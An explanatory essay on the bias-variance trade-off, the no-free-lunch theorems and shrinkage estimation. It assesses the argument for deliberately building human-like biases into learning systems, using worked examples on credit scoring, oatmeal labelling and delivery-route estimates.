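# The bias-variance trade-off as an argument for deliberately biased learning systems

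## What "bias" means and the argument for building it in

The bias-variance trade-off is a principle of statistics and machine learning about prediction from limited data. A method that uses a fixed assumption tends to repeat the same mistake whatever data it receives, while a method that follows its data closely makes mistakes that change with the data. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, and when data are scarce, the method with the fixed assumption can predict better overall. Some researchers argue from this that biases should be deliberately built into AI systems. *Why we need biased AI* (Fabi and Hagendorff, 2022) proposes copying some of the biases that psychologists have found in human judgement and adding others on ethical grounds. Whether the trade-off supports this proposal depends a good deal on what "bias" means, and the word has at least four meanings in this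 literature.

### Learning from a sample

*Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) uses the example of a bank that wants a program to advise it on loan applications. The bank has a training set of records on past applicants, with facts such as income and credit history and an outcome for each person. Suppose the outcome is whether the borrower repaid. Training searches a family of formulas for the one whose outputs are closest to the recorded outcomes, usually measured by the sum of the squared differences.

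The bank wants predictions for people who are not in its records of past borrowers, and a model's ability to make them is called generalisation. A good fit to the records does not guarantee generalisation, since infinitely many formulas match any finite set of records perfectly and most of them merely memorise it. If the family of formulas is very large, the search may overfit, which means it settles on a formula that fits accidents of the sample. For example, if three borrowers from the same street happened to default, the formula might give a lower score to everyone who lives there. If the family is too small, the model underfits, and even the best formula fits old and new cases equally badly. To tell the two problems apart, developers hold back some records as a test set and compare the model's errors on them with its errors on the training set, the records used to fit it. An overfitted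 model does well on the training set and much worse on the test set.

### Four meanings of the word

Dietterich and Kong's *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* defines a method's statistical bias on a new case as its average prediction minus the true value. The average is over the predictions the method would make if it were trained afresh on each of many samples of the same size from the same source. The variance is the average squared distance between the individual predictions and that average. If the truth is a sine wave and the method can only draw straight lines, the lines will differ from sample to sample, but their average will still miss the wave's bumps. The error also includes noise, which no method can remove because the outcome itself is partly random.

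Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the training data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave "bias" this sense in 1980. A decision-tree program, which sorts cases by a branching series of questions, usually tries small trees first and stops when one fits, so its inductive bias is a preference for small trees. Such a preference can lead to statistical bias, but not necessarily much. Dietterich and Kong tested the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example, on an artificial problem with six classes. It made 2,074 errors on average, of which they traced only 377 to statistical bias.

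A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a norm of logic or probability. In anchoring, for example, people lean too heavily on the first figure they hear. Psychologists often trace such departures to heuristics, which are simple decision rules that ignore part of the available information.

In the news, "bias" mostly means the unfair treatment of groups, as when a bank turns down creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. The purpose of any lending model is to treat applicants differently. Hellström and colleagues point out that refusing people with very low incomes is technically the same operation as refusing people of a certain ethnicity, and that the difference is in what a society considers unfair. They list nine statistical conditions that a fair model might have to meet, some of which are incompatible with each other.

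A lending model can have one of these biases without another. Suppose a bank pulls every applicant's estimated risk of default halfway towards the overall average. The estimates are now statistically biased, too high for safe applicants and too low for risky ones. But if two ethnic groups contain the same mix of safe and risky applicants, the errors affect both groups equally.

Real credit data show the reverse case. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million American consumers to mortgage and demographic records, and measured how well a widely used credit score predicted later default. The chance that a random defaulter had a worse score than a random non-defaulter was about 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and about 9 per cent lower for people on low incomes. They note in a footnote that this shortfall need not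 be statistical bias, because the errors within each group may still average out to zero. The errors still do harm, because a lender who knows that a score is imprecise gives it less weight, so a good score helps the applicant less. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equal precision would shrink the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Training a separate model for each group barely helped. Much of the imprecision came from the credit files themselves, which held fewer loans and shorter histories for the disadvantaged groups.

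A model can also pass a test for bias because the test uses the wrong standard of truth. If the recorded outcomes are the decisions of prejudiced loan officers, a model can reproduce them with equal error rates for every group. Hellström and colleagues would call that model just as biased as the bank.

All of these cases involve inductive bias, because without it a model could not predict anything about a new applicant. Human cognitive biases may be absent from all of them. For example, a loan officer may anchor on the first number in the file, but a model that learns from repayment records does not.

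### The argument for deliberate bias

Fabi and Hagendorff distinguish three senses of "bias" in their preprint: unfairness, inductive bias and cognitive bias. They do not list statistical bias, although their argument for deliberately biased learning systems relies heavily on it.

1. A learner cannot generalise from a limited sample without an inductive bias, because too many generalisations fit the sample.
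2. Prediction error comes partly from statistical bias and partly from variance. Where data are few or noisy, a simpler and more biased method can remove more variance than it adds in bias.
3. Many real settings are uncertain, complex and changing. A model with many free parameters will there fit the accidents of past data, and will be slow to adapt.
4. Human heuristics, and the cognitive biases that go with them, are simplifications that evolution and experience have fitted to such settings.
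5. Designers of learning systems for such settings should therefore build in skews modelled on human cognitive biases.

Fabi and Hagendorff, following the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, argue that the larger benefit of heuristics is accuracy and that saving effort is only a by-product. They therefore defend heuristics for computers while conceding that computers don't face the limits on time and brainpower that make people need shortcuts. Ignoring information can improve a forecast when much of the information is accidental. The argument thus depends on prediction error, which is why the bias-variance trade-off matters so much to it. Their ethical proposal, to select training data for desirable traits, rests instead on the claim that no data set is neutral to begin with.

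Fabi and Hagendorff expect no gain from imitating human biases in stable, calculable tasks such as chess or Go, where complex learning methods succeed if they have enough data. They also expect none in closed classification problems with nearly unlimited computing power and little novelty. They deny that heuristics are better in general, and they leave open the details of how to combine a heuristic with a neural network. They describe the preprint as a "first tentative step" that is speculative in places. The journal version, *Why we need biased AI* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2024), first came out in 2023. Its subtitle includes only cognitive biases, while the preprint's also included ethical ones.

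### Bias as a broken symmetry

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, also hold that bias is often useful. To cover all the senses of the word, they adopt the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition of a bias as a violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context. A biased coin breaks the symmetry between heads and tails without wronging anyone. A learner with an inductive bias favours some of the generalisations that fit its data over others. In an earlier draft, *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2024), they remark that Fabi and Hagendorff's typology has no place for plain error. Their own account includes it, because a model that misrepresents its object breaks the match between the two.

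On this definition, a bias is neither good nor bad in itself. Waters and Honenberger give three grounds for rejecting a bias: it makes a representation less accurate, distributes something unfairly, or departs from a valid ideal of reasoning. These grounds are not always decisive, because a departure from one ideal may serve another.

Kelly's definition is very broad. The philosopher Johnson (2024) warns in *Varieties of Bias* that the word is used so broadly that the concept may become too unwieldy to study systematically, and a single formula does not quite remove that worry. Whether something counts as biased depends almost entirely on which symmetry one picks as the standard, and Kelly's definition leaves that choice open. The definition is useful in practice as a requirement that anyone who calls a system biased, or proposes to make it so, should specify which symmetry it breaks and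 why breaking it is good or bad in that setting.

Waters and Honenberger apply this demand to the trade-off. Where variance is the problem, some biases will remove more error than they add, while others will reduce variance but add more error than they remove. A designer with no reason to prefer one bias to another therefore risks making the system worse with any of them. If the designer does have a reason, it comes from evidence about the task, which makes the choice much less "biased" than the word suggests. They add that the benefit is only relative, because a model with equally low variance and less bias would normally be preferable.

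Dietterich and Kong had shown the harm clearly on their six-class problem. An ordinary decision-tree program, C4.5, misclassified 2,834 test points on average, with 1,788 of the errors due to statistical bias and 1,046 to variance. They then required every final branch of the tree to hold at least 25 training examples, which kept the trees small. Variance fell to 195, but statistical bias rose to 4,281, and total error increased by more than half. The restriction reduced variance as intended, but small trees cannot follow the problem's slanting class boundaries.

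### The inferences that need checking

Fabi and Hagendorff's opening premise, that a learner must have some inductive bias, is sound, but it is no reason to give a learner a particular bias or to add to the bias it has. They describe present neural networks as often close to a blank slate, without prior knowledge. Yet if no learner can generalise without an inductive bias, a network that generalises already has one, in its architecture and training procedure. A different or stronger bias may or may not do better on the task at hand. Waters and Honenberger observe that among all the generalisations consistent with a training set, at least one gets every new case wrong. A learner that preferred that generalisation would also have an inductive bias, but would be no better than a learner that refused to predict.

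The argument from statistical bias to cognitive bias relies partly on the shared word. The trade-off concerns a method's average prediction and its spread over many samples, while psychologists identify a cognitive bias by comparing judgements with a norm of reasoning. A learner can therefore have a cognitive bias without any statistical bias. For example, suppose a learner estimates an average from ten independent observations. If it weights them equally, its estimate has one tenth of the variance of a single observation. If it instead anchors on the first observation, giving it half the weight and spreading the other half evenly over the remaining nine, the estimate is still right on average, so its statistical bias is zero, but its variance is about 0.28 of that of a single observation. Anchoring, a textbook cognitive bias, has nearly tripled the variance without improving the estimate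 in any other way. Other human biases may well reduce variance, but this would have to be shown for each one.

The gap is wider for ethical skews. Hellström and colleagues imagine people who label training data for a lender and, out of kindness, approve applicants from a disadvantaged group "too often". One may defend this practice as a correction of past injustice, but the bias-variance trade-off is relevant only to a different defence, that the practice lowers prediction error.

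The last inference extends the argument from a fixed environment to a changing one. Dietterich and Kong's definitions assume that every sample comes from the same source and that the underlying pattern doesn't change. Overfitting then means mistaking the accidents of one sample for the pattern behind all of them. When the environment changes, the pattern changes too, and a method can fail badly without having overfitted. Fabi and Hagendorff conflate the two problems when they equate unpredictable data with a difference between training and test sets. Suppose a lender builds in the assumption that about 3 per cent of borrowers default. In ordinary years this steadies the estimates for small groups of customers. In a recession that raises the rate to 8 per cent, the same assumption holds every estimate down, and the more firmly the designer has built it in, the longer the model will go on approving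 loans that fail. A rule that uses only the last few months of data would detect the change sooner, but its estimates would have more variance in ordinary years.

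## Establishing that an assumption is needed: the no-free-lunch theorems

The argument for deliberately biased systems starts from the premise that a learner needs an inductive bias to generalise. Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no preference among the hypotheses that fit its data cannot classify a case it has not seen. In the 1990s other computer scientists developed this idea into the no-free-lunch theorems. The theorems do not prove that each task needs its own specially designed learner, though engineers often cite them as proof of this.

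### Mitchell's unbiased learner

In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) use the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no features: whether it is hot, whether its colour is bright and whether it smells. These features give eight kinds of bowl, each of which may be tasty or bad. There are therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings of all eight kinds, and one of them is true.

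Suppose the person has tried six of the eight kinds of bowl. Only four labellings match all six results. Each untried kind is tasty in two of them and bad in the other two, so a learner with no preference among the four can only guess. Trying a seventh kind rules out two of the four, and the remaining two differ on the eighth. Each tasting settles one kind of bowl and gives no information about the others.

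The candidate-elimination algorithm is a classic program that keeps track of every rule consistent with its data. Riddle (1999) points out in lecture notes on machine learning that it can generalise only because it assumes that the right rule is a conjunction, such as "hot and bright". Only 28 of the 256 labellings have this form, counting the one in which no bowl is tasty. Suppose the four cold kinds of oatmeal were bad and two hot kinds were tasty, one dull and odourless and the other bright and smelly. The only conjunction that fits is "hot", so the program predicts that the other two hot kinds are tasty too. But if hot oatmeal is tasty only when it is either both bright and smelly or neither, both predictions are wrong. The assumption allows the program to make predictions, but whether they are right depends on the oatmeal.

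Designers can build such assumptions into different parts of a learning system. In a survey, Gordon and Desjardins distinguish representational biases from procedural ones. The restriction to conjunctions is representational, since it limits the rules a program can express, while trying small decision trees first is procedural. An assumption may also go unstated. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction (2026)*, Bayesians state their assumption at the start, as a prior, and learn nothing about unseen cases if they give every possible labelling the same weight. Frequentists use no prior, but they supply an assumption as they go along, through the hypotheses they choose to test and the order in which they test them.

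### Equal averages

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer generalised the counting argument to every learning algorithm. They showed that if all possible problems of a given kind have equal weight and there are two labels, every algorithm has an average error rate of one half on cases outside its training set. The oatmeal example shows why. The table gives the number of mistakes that three learners make on the two untried bowls, A and B, under each of the four remaining labellings.

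| True labels of A and B | Predicts tasty, tasty | Predicts bad, bad | Predicts tasty, bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| tasty, tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| tasty, bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bad, tasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| bad, bad | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same happens whatever labels the six training bowls had, and the theorem also covers problems in which the labels are partly random. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On his reading, for example, cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the model that does best on held-back data, has no more formal justification than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the model that does worst.

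Under the uniform average, the gains and losses from a built-in skew cancel. Suppose a designer changes the oatmeal program so that it predicts "tasty" for both untried bowls instead of "bad". The program now makes two fewer mistakes if both bowls are tasty and two more if both are bad. The same is true of anchoring or a skew chosen on ethical grounds, and the opposite skew would do equally well. The theorem therefore shows that a learner needs some bias, but not whether a particular bias will help or do harm.

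The textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) gives a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that does not average over problems. For every learner there is a task on which its expected error rate is more than a quarter, even if its training sample is half as large as the whole set of possible cases. Another learner makes no mistakes on that task because its assumptions fit. This rules out a universal learner, but it does not show how often a given learner will encounter such a task.

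### The choice of error measure

The equal averages hold for the error rate, which counts every mistake as one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that they need not hold for other measures. Squared error, the usual measure in discussions of the bias-variance trade-off, is one exception. Write 1 for tasty and 0 for bad, and let a learner predict any number p between them. Under the uniform average, half of the unseen labels are 1 and half are 0, so the average squared error is

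½(1 − p)² + ½p² = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)².

A learner that always predicts one half therefore has an average squared error of 0.25, while one that always predicts 0, or always predicts 1, averages 0.5. Pulling every prediction towards the middle reduces average squared error even when there is nothing to learn. But the learner that predicts one half hasn't generalised. It makes the same prediction for every bowl, and would still be wrong half the time if it had to answer yes or no.

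Unequal losses have a similar effect. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, mention the objection that one kind of mistake may be worse than another. Suppose a lender loses five units on a loan that fails and one unit when it refuses a good borrower. If half of the unseen applicants would default, approving everyone costs 2.5 units per applicant on average and refusing everyone costs 0.5. A skew towards refusal is then the better choice, even without evidence about individual applicants. Only the costs justify this skew, so the lender would have to defend them and could not appeal to better prediction.

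### Objections to the uniform average

The main objection to Wolpert's conclusion is that giving equal weight to all problems amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If every labelling is equally likely, past cases carry no information about new ones, so it is not surprising that no algorithm beats chance. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, a uniform distribution over possible sky colours makes green just as likely as blue tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

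Wolpert was aware of this and did not claim that algorithms perform equally well in practice. He replied that the world may well favour some algorithms, but that anyone who uses one should have to show that it suits the world. Several critics accepted this burden and argued that the real distribution of problems is uneven. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think these critics conceded too much, because a uniform distribution is itself a strong assumption about the world, and Wolpert gave no good reason to believe it. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of an objective probability distribution over all possible learning problems.

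This seems right, but the uneven distribution of real problems must also make seen cases informative about unseen ones. Lattimore and Hutter point out that all algorithms still do equally well under some uneven distributions with certain symmetries. *Overfitting has a limitation (2025)* measures unevenness by Rényi entropy, which is low when a few problems carry most of the probability. The original theorem no longer applies once the entropy is known to be small, although the paper proves a counterpart for uneven distributions.

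In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) reaches sceptical results without any distribution over problems. In the simplest case, a learner watches an endless sequence of zeros and ones and guesses each digit before it appears. It succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. The sequences on which any given method succeeds can be put in a numbered list, because each finite opening has only one continuation that matches the method's guesses from then on. The sequences on which it fails are too numerous for any such list. Each method also has an "evil twin", such as one that always makes the opposite guess, which succeeds on an entirely different set of sequences.

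Belot also quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who showed how to construct a sequence that any given learning machine fails to learn, by making each digit the opposite of the machine's guess. A second machine can learn this sequence and everything the first can, but the same method produces another sequence that the second machine fails to learn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that results of this kind contradict the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, since some are strictly better than others, although none is best.

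These results are hard to apply to a working system. Belot is comparing infinite sets, not frequencies, when he describes failure as far more common than success. A lender's borrowers are not a random draw from all infinite sequences, so the comparison gives no estimate of how often a credit model will fail.

### Algorithms that take an assumption as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconcile learning theory with the no-free-lunch theorems by arguing that the theorems concern "data-only" algorithms, which turn a training sample into predictions with no further input. Many standard methods also need a model that contains the user's assumptions. A Bayesian method, for example, needs a prior. Empirical risk minimisation, probably the most common method, needs a set of candidate rules, from which it picks the one with the fewest errors on the training data.

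If a method picks the rule with the fewest training errors from a set of F rules, and the sample contains n independent cases from the same source as the new ones, the expected error rate of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most √(ln F / (2n)). With 10,000 cases, the excess is at most 1.9 percentage points for 1,000 rules and 2.6 for a million. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most training errors, will end up close to the worst rule in the set, so it is misleading to call the two methods equally justified.

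The guarantee is consistent with Wolpert's theorem. If every problem is equally likely, with enough data relative to the number of rules, the best and worst rules in the set will both have error rates near one half. Empirical risk minimisation still finds a rule close to the best, but that rule does little better than guessing. The method can't do better than the best rule in the set the user gives it.

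In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2024) bases a qualified argument for simplicity on this kind of guarantee. A more limited set of rules makes overfitting less likely, so the user can be more confident of finding nearly the best rule in it. However, the theory does not guarantee that the best rule is any good, and restricting the set too far excludes the rules that work. How far to restrict it therefore depends on what the user already knows about the task. Regularisation does not avoid the problem. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor (2026)* reports that a no-free-lunch result also holds for methods that weight rules differently instead of excluding some outright.

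A designer who wants to bias a learning system can treat the bias as part of the input. The guarantee then justifies the procedure that combines the bias with the data, but the bias itself needs separate support. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this leads to a regress, since any evidence for one assumption will rest on others. They regard this as the philosophical problem of induction, which machine learning did not create and cannot be expected to solve.

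Most modern neural networks could represent almost any function, so the set of functions they can express hardly counts as an assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest that their inductive bias comes largely from stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which adjusts a network in small steps and tends to arrive at simple solutions.

### Is simplicity a universal assumption?

If a learner must have a preference, a preference for simple explanations might serve for every task. The usual formal version measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. A million ones in a row have low complexity, because "print a million ones" is a short program. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because the shortest program must list nearly all of them. Very few strings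 are simple in this sense. At most one in 512 strings of a given length has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. The uniform average in Wolpert's theorem is therefore almost entirely an average over problems without a pattern.

Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform distribution with one that gives more weight to problems with short programs. They prove that, when only a few cases remain unseen and the problem is large enough, some algorithm has an average error rate below one half. They describe this free lunch as "possibly small" and the result as extremely weak. They have a stronger result for an algorithm that always chooses the simplest labelling consistent with its training data. If a 1,000-bit program could generate the labels of a million cases, and the algorithm sees a random tenth of them, its error rate on the rest will be at most about 2 per cent.

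The algorithm needs a broad sample of training cases. In one example there are 16 cases, numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, and the label is the first digit. If the algorithm sees only the first eight cases, all labelled 0, the simplest hypothesis is that every label is 0, which is wrong for the other eight. The algorithm is also impossible to run, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, though ordinary compression software can approximate it.

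Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real data are mostly simple in this sense and that neural networks already prefer simple solutions. To test the first claim, they used trained networks to compress the labels of real data sets. For most of the tables and for two well-known image collections, the compressed labels and the network together took up less space than a plain list of the labels. This would almost never happen with random labels.

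They then looked for the preference in networks. In one experiment they took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per feature, and trained image-recognition networks on these images. Such networks have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which makes no sense for a table. The networks still predicted new cases well. A theoretical limit on their error, calculated from how far the trained networks could be compressed, came close to the error they made.

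In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, favoured simple sequences more strongly than the smaller ones. Untrained copies of the earlier model GPT-2, with random parameters, also produced simple sequences far more often than complicated ones, which suggests that the tendency does not come from training alone, although training strengthened it.

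The GPT-2 result is strong evidence that a network has an inductive bias before it sees any data, although the experiment used a narrow definition of simplicity, under which a short sequence was simple only if it repeated a pattern. The experiment with tables is more relevant to practice because it measured error on real tasks. Goldblum and colleagues attribute the preference mostly to the design of the networks. They point out that networks can generalise well even without gradient-based training, which counts against Sterkenburg and Grünwald's emphasis on stochastic gradient descent. The disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to change a network's bias through its design or its training.

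Goldblum and colleagues also dispute that people must choose a specialised learner for each task by hand. Suppose a developer picks the best of 100 million models by their scores on 20,000 held-back cases. The chosen model's error rate on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the held-back cases, with a probability above 99 per cent. The margin is so small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models. Goldblum and colleagues recommend flexible models with a mild preference for simplicity over models with strict limits. Their example is a high-degree polynomial, which can follow very wavy curves, with a penalty on its higher-degree terms. It did at least as well as a simple polynomial when data were scarce and as well as an unpenalised one when data were plentiful. They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in debates about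 which inductive biases to use.

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) is sceptical that simplicity can be a universal assumption. Solomonoff induction is a prediction method that favours sequences with short programs and, in theory, eventually learns every computable pattern. No computer can run it, and by Putnam's argument, any predictor that a computer can run will fail on some computable sequence. Complexity also depends on the programming language. Switching from one language to another changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed amount, but that amount depends on the two languages and has no upper limit. With a suitable choice of language, any working method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, so the advice to approximate it gives a designer very little guidance.

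Sterkenburg does not deny that networks favour some kinds of simplicity, or that this may help to explain their success, but considers the discovery only a starting point, because researchers still have to find out for which data the preference works. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor (2026)* makes a similar point about recent theories of why networks that fit their training data perfectly can still predict well. The simplicity preference in these theories is a substantive assumption about which models are good, and this assumption includes the choice of a language for describing the models.

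Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that one mild assumption, a preference for simplicity, suits many of the data sets people care about. This is an empirical claim that could have turned out false. Sterkenburg objects to calling the assumption universal. One can accept both the evidence and the objection, and conclude that a preference for simplicity works on a wide range of tasks but will fail on others.

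### What the theorems license

The theorems support the claim that a learner needs some assumption, but they do not favour any particular assumption or show that each task needs its own. A designer who adds a bias modelled on human judgement to a neural network therefore has to show that it improves on the network's existing bias, which in many cases is a preference for simplicity that works reasonably well.

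The evidence for simplicity doesn't favor human biases in particular either, even though many heuristics are simple rules. "Give extra weight to the first number" and "give extra weight to the last number" have descriptions of about the same length, so a general preference for short descriptions gives no reason to choose the first rule, which is the human one, over the second.

A designer can compare the candidates by experiment. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a guarantee for a simple form of cross-validation, which trains every candidate on half of the data and keeps the one that does best on the other half. With m candidates and n cases in total, the chosen candidate's expected error rate is at most √(ln m / n) above that of the best candidate trained on the same half. If the candidates are a network with a skew and the same network without it, 10,000 cases are enough to bring this margin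 below one percentage point. The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the data. It applies whether the skew is based on a psychological theory or the designer made it up.

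## Finding out whether variance is the problem

Comparing two systems on held-back data shows which one predicts better, but not why. A skew that adds statistical bias can lower the overall error only by reducing variance, so a designer considering one needs to know how much of the current error comes from variance. The bias-variance decomposition, a formula that splits expected squared error into three parts, one of which is variance, makes it possible to measure this.

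### The three parts of squared error

Suppose a delivery company wants to know how many minutes a new route saves. The saving varies from day to day with the traffic, with a standard deviation of four minutes (a variance of 16). The company tests the route on four days and uses the average saving as its prediction for any later day.

Let g be the true mean saving, y the saving on some later day and f the company's prediction. Four other test days would have produced a different f, so let m be the average of f over all the sets of four test days that the company might have had. The error on the later day is the sum of three gaps:

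y − f = (y − g) + (g − m) + (m − f).

Squaring the right-hand side gives the squares of the three gaps, plus twice the product of each pair. Averaged over all later days and all sets of test days, every one of these products is zero:

- (y − g)(g − m) averages to zero because g − m is a fixed number and g is the mean of y.
- (y − g)(m − f) averages to zero because the traffic on the later day is independent of the traffic on the test days. The average of the product is therefore the product of the two averages, both of which are zero.
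- (g − m)(m − f) averages to zero because g − m is fixed and m is the mean of f.

Only the squares remain:

average of (y − f)² = (g − m)² + average of (m − f)² + average of (y − g)².

The terms on the right are the squared statistical bias, the variance and the noise. For a model with inputs, such as a credit-scoring model, the same derivation applies to each applicant separately, and the results can then be averaged.

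The company's plain average has no statistical bias, since m equals g. Its variance is the daily variance divided by the number of days, 16/4 = 4. Its expected squared error is therefore 4 when used to estimate the mean saving and 4 + 16 = 20 when used to predict a single day's saving.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat gave essentially this derivation in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). Statisticians had discussed the tension between the two kinds of error since the early 1950s, but according to Neal's *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), the 1992 article introduced the decomposition to machine learning.

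### When bias and variance trade off

The decomposition is an identity that holds for every method, and it sets no lower limit on bias and variance together. For example, the company could reduce the variance of its estimate by testing the route for another month, and the bias would stay at zero. Adding a random number to the estimate would increase the variance without reducing the bias. A trade-off is a further claim, that reducing one part will increase the other, and it needs evidence for each method and each kind of change.

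Geman and colleagues first wrote that there is "often a tradeoff" between bias and variance, but a few pages later that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Neal rejects the general claim. There is good evidence of a trade-off for some methods, such as nearest-neighbour prediction when the number of neighbours changes, or polynomial curves when their degree changes. The evidence was always weaker for neural networks. When Geman and colleagues trained networks of increasing size to read handwritten digits, variance fell over roughly the last two thirds of the range of sizes. They attributed this to difficulties in training and kept their claim. Neal later found bias and variance falling together in much wider networks.

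Even for decision trees, the textbook pattern is less common than one might expect. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One and Squared Loss* (Domingos, 2000) extended the decomposition to predictions that are either right or wrong. For a longer version of the paper, Domingos limited the depth of decision trees on 30 standard data sets. The usual trade-off between bias and variance would make a medium depth best, but this happened on only 10 data sets. On 14, the best tree had no depth limit, and on the other 6 it had a single split.

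*On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off* (Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) proves that no method can avoid a trade-off between bias and variance in some problems with too few observations to estimate every unknown quantity separately. One example is recovering a curve of unknown shape from noisy measurements. To estimate the curve's height at one point, a method has to use measurements from nearby points, where the height is slightly different, and this makes some bias unavoidable. But the best methods do not always balance squared bias and variance, since in one of the problems a method can reach the best possible error rate with much less variance than squared bias.

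The delivery company has only one unknown and can estimate it without bias, but the Cramér–Rao bound still limits how low the variance can go. If the daily savings follow a normal distribution, the variance of any estimate from four days is at least 4(1 + b)², where b is the rate at which the bias changes as the true mean changes. An estimate that is unbiased for every true mean has b = 0, so its variance is at least 4. To get a lower variance, the company needs an estimate with negative b, which means its expected value changes by less than the true mean does.

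### Pulling an estimate towards a fixed value

Suppose the company's planners believe that new routes rarely save much time, so they halve the average. This is shrinkage towards zero. Halving the estimate halves its spread, which reduces the variance from 4 to 1. The estimate now averages half the true saving, so its bias is minus half the true saving.

If the route saves 2 minutes, the bias is −1 and the expected squared error is 1 + 1 = 2, half the plain average's error of 4. If it saves 10 minutes, the bias is −5 and the error is 25 + 1 = 26, more than six times that of the plain average. The improvement in the first case is harder to see in daily predictions, because noise adds 16 to the error of either estimate, so the error falls only from 20 to 18.

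More test days reduce the variance but have no effect on the bias:

| Test days | Error of the plain average | Error if halved, true saving 2 | Error if halved, true saving 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 26 |
| 12 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 25.33 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 1.01 | 25.01 |

If the true saving is 2 minutes, halving the estimate reduces the error when there are fewer than 12 test days. With 400 days, halving the estimate makes the error about 25 times as large, even though the planners' belief is just as accurate.

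The general condition is easy to derive. Let s be the standard error of the plain estimate, which is the square root of its variance, and d the distance between the truth and the target, the value towards which the designer pulls the estimate. If the designer keeps a fraction c of the gap between the estimate and the target, the variance is c²s² and the squared bias is (1 − c)²d². Shrinkage therefore lowers the error if

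c²s² + (1 − c)²d² < s².

Moving c²s² to the right gives (1 − c)²d² < (1 − c²)s². Since 1 − c² = (1 − c)(1 + c), dividing both sides by (1 − c)² and taking the square root gives

d < s √((1 + c)/(1 − c)).

Halving has c = ½, so it reduces the mean squared error only if the target lies within √3, or about 1.73, standard errors of the truth. With four test days the standard error is 2 minutes, so the planners' target can be wrong by up to 3.5 minutes. With 400 days it can be wrong by only 0.35 minutes. A smaller skew can still help when the target is less accurate. If the planners keep 90 per cent of the estimate, the target can be wrong by up to 8.7 minutes with four test days, but even a perfect target would reduce the mean squared error by only 19 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for halving.

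The fraction that gives the lowest error is c = d²/(d² + s²). With four test days, this is one half for a true saving of 2 minutes. For a true saving of 10 minutes it is 0.96, which lowers the error from 4 to 3.85. So a pull towards any target helps if it is weak enough, but the right strength depends on how far the target is from the true saving, which the company is running the test to find out.

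Turney's *How to Shift Bias* similarly describes inductive bias by its strength and correctness. A strong bias restricts a learner to a few hypotheses, and a correct bias allows it to choose the true hypothesis. If the planners ignored the test days and always answered "zero", their inductive bias would be as strong as possible and their variance would be zero. If the route saved no time, their statistical bias would also be zero, and there would be no trade-off. If it saved 10 minutes, their squared error would be 100. A strong inductive bias can therefore result in low or high statistical bias, depending on whether it is correct.

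Turney's own model shows that a skew can also increase variance. Its learner answers yes-or-no questions. It gives a built-in answer with a probability equal to the strength of its bias, and otherwise copies a label from its training data. If the labels are all correct, the built-in answer is wrong, and the strength is one half, the learner is right half the time, which gives a squared bias of ¼ and a variance of ¼. Without the skew, both would be zero. The planners' shrinkage avoids the extra variance because it mixes the data and the assumption in the same proportion every time. A skew that affects a system's outputs only on some random occasions may not avoid it.

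### Letting the data set the strength

When there are several quantities to estimate, the data can show how far a set of targets is from the truth. In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published a method that uses this information. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) explains the method and applies it to three examples.

Suppose the company tests k different routes for four days each, and shrinks all k averages towards targets chosen in advance, such as zero. Let S be the sum of the squared distances between the averages and their targets. The James-Stein method keeps the fraction

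c = 1 − (k − 2)s²/S

of each distance. If the averages are no further from their targets than the noise alone would put them, S is small and the pull is strong. If the targets are far from the truth, S is large and the method leaves the averages almost unchanged. In effect, the term (k − 2)s²/S estimates s²/(d² + s²), the ideal amount of shrinkage for a typical route. When S is very small the formula would make c negative, and Efron and Morris recommend setting it to zero in that case.

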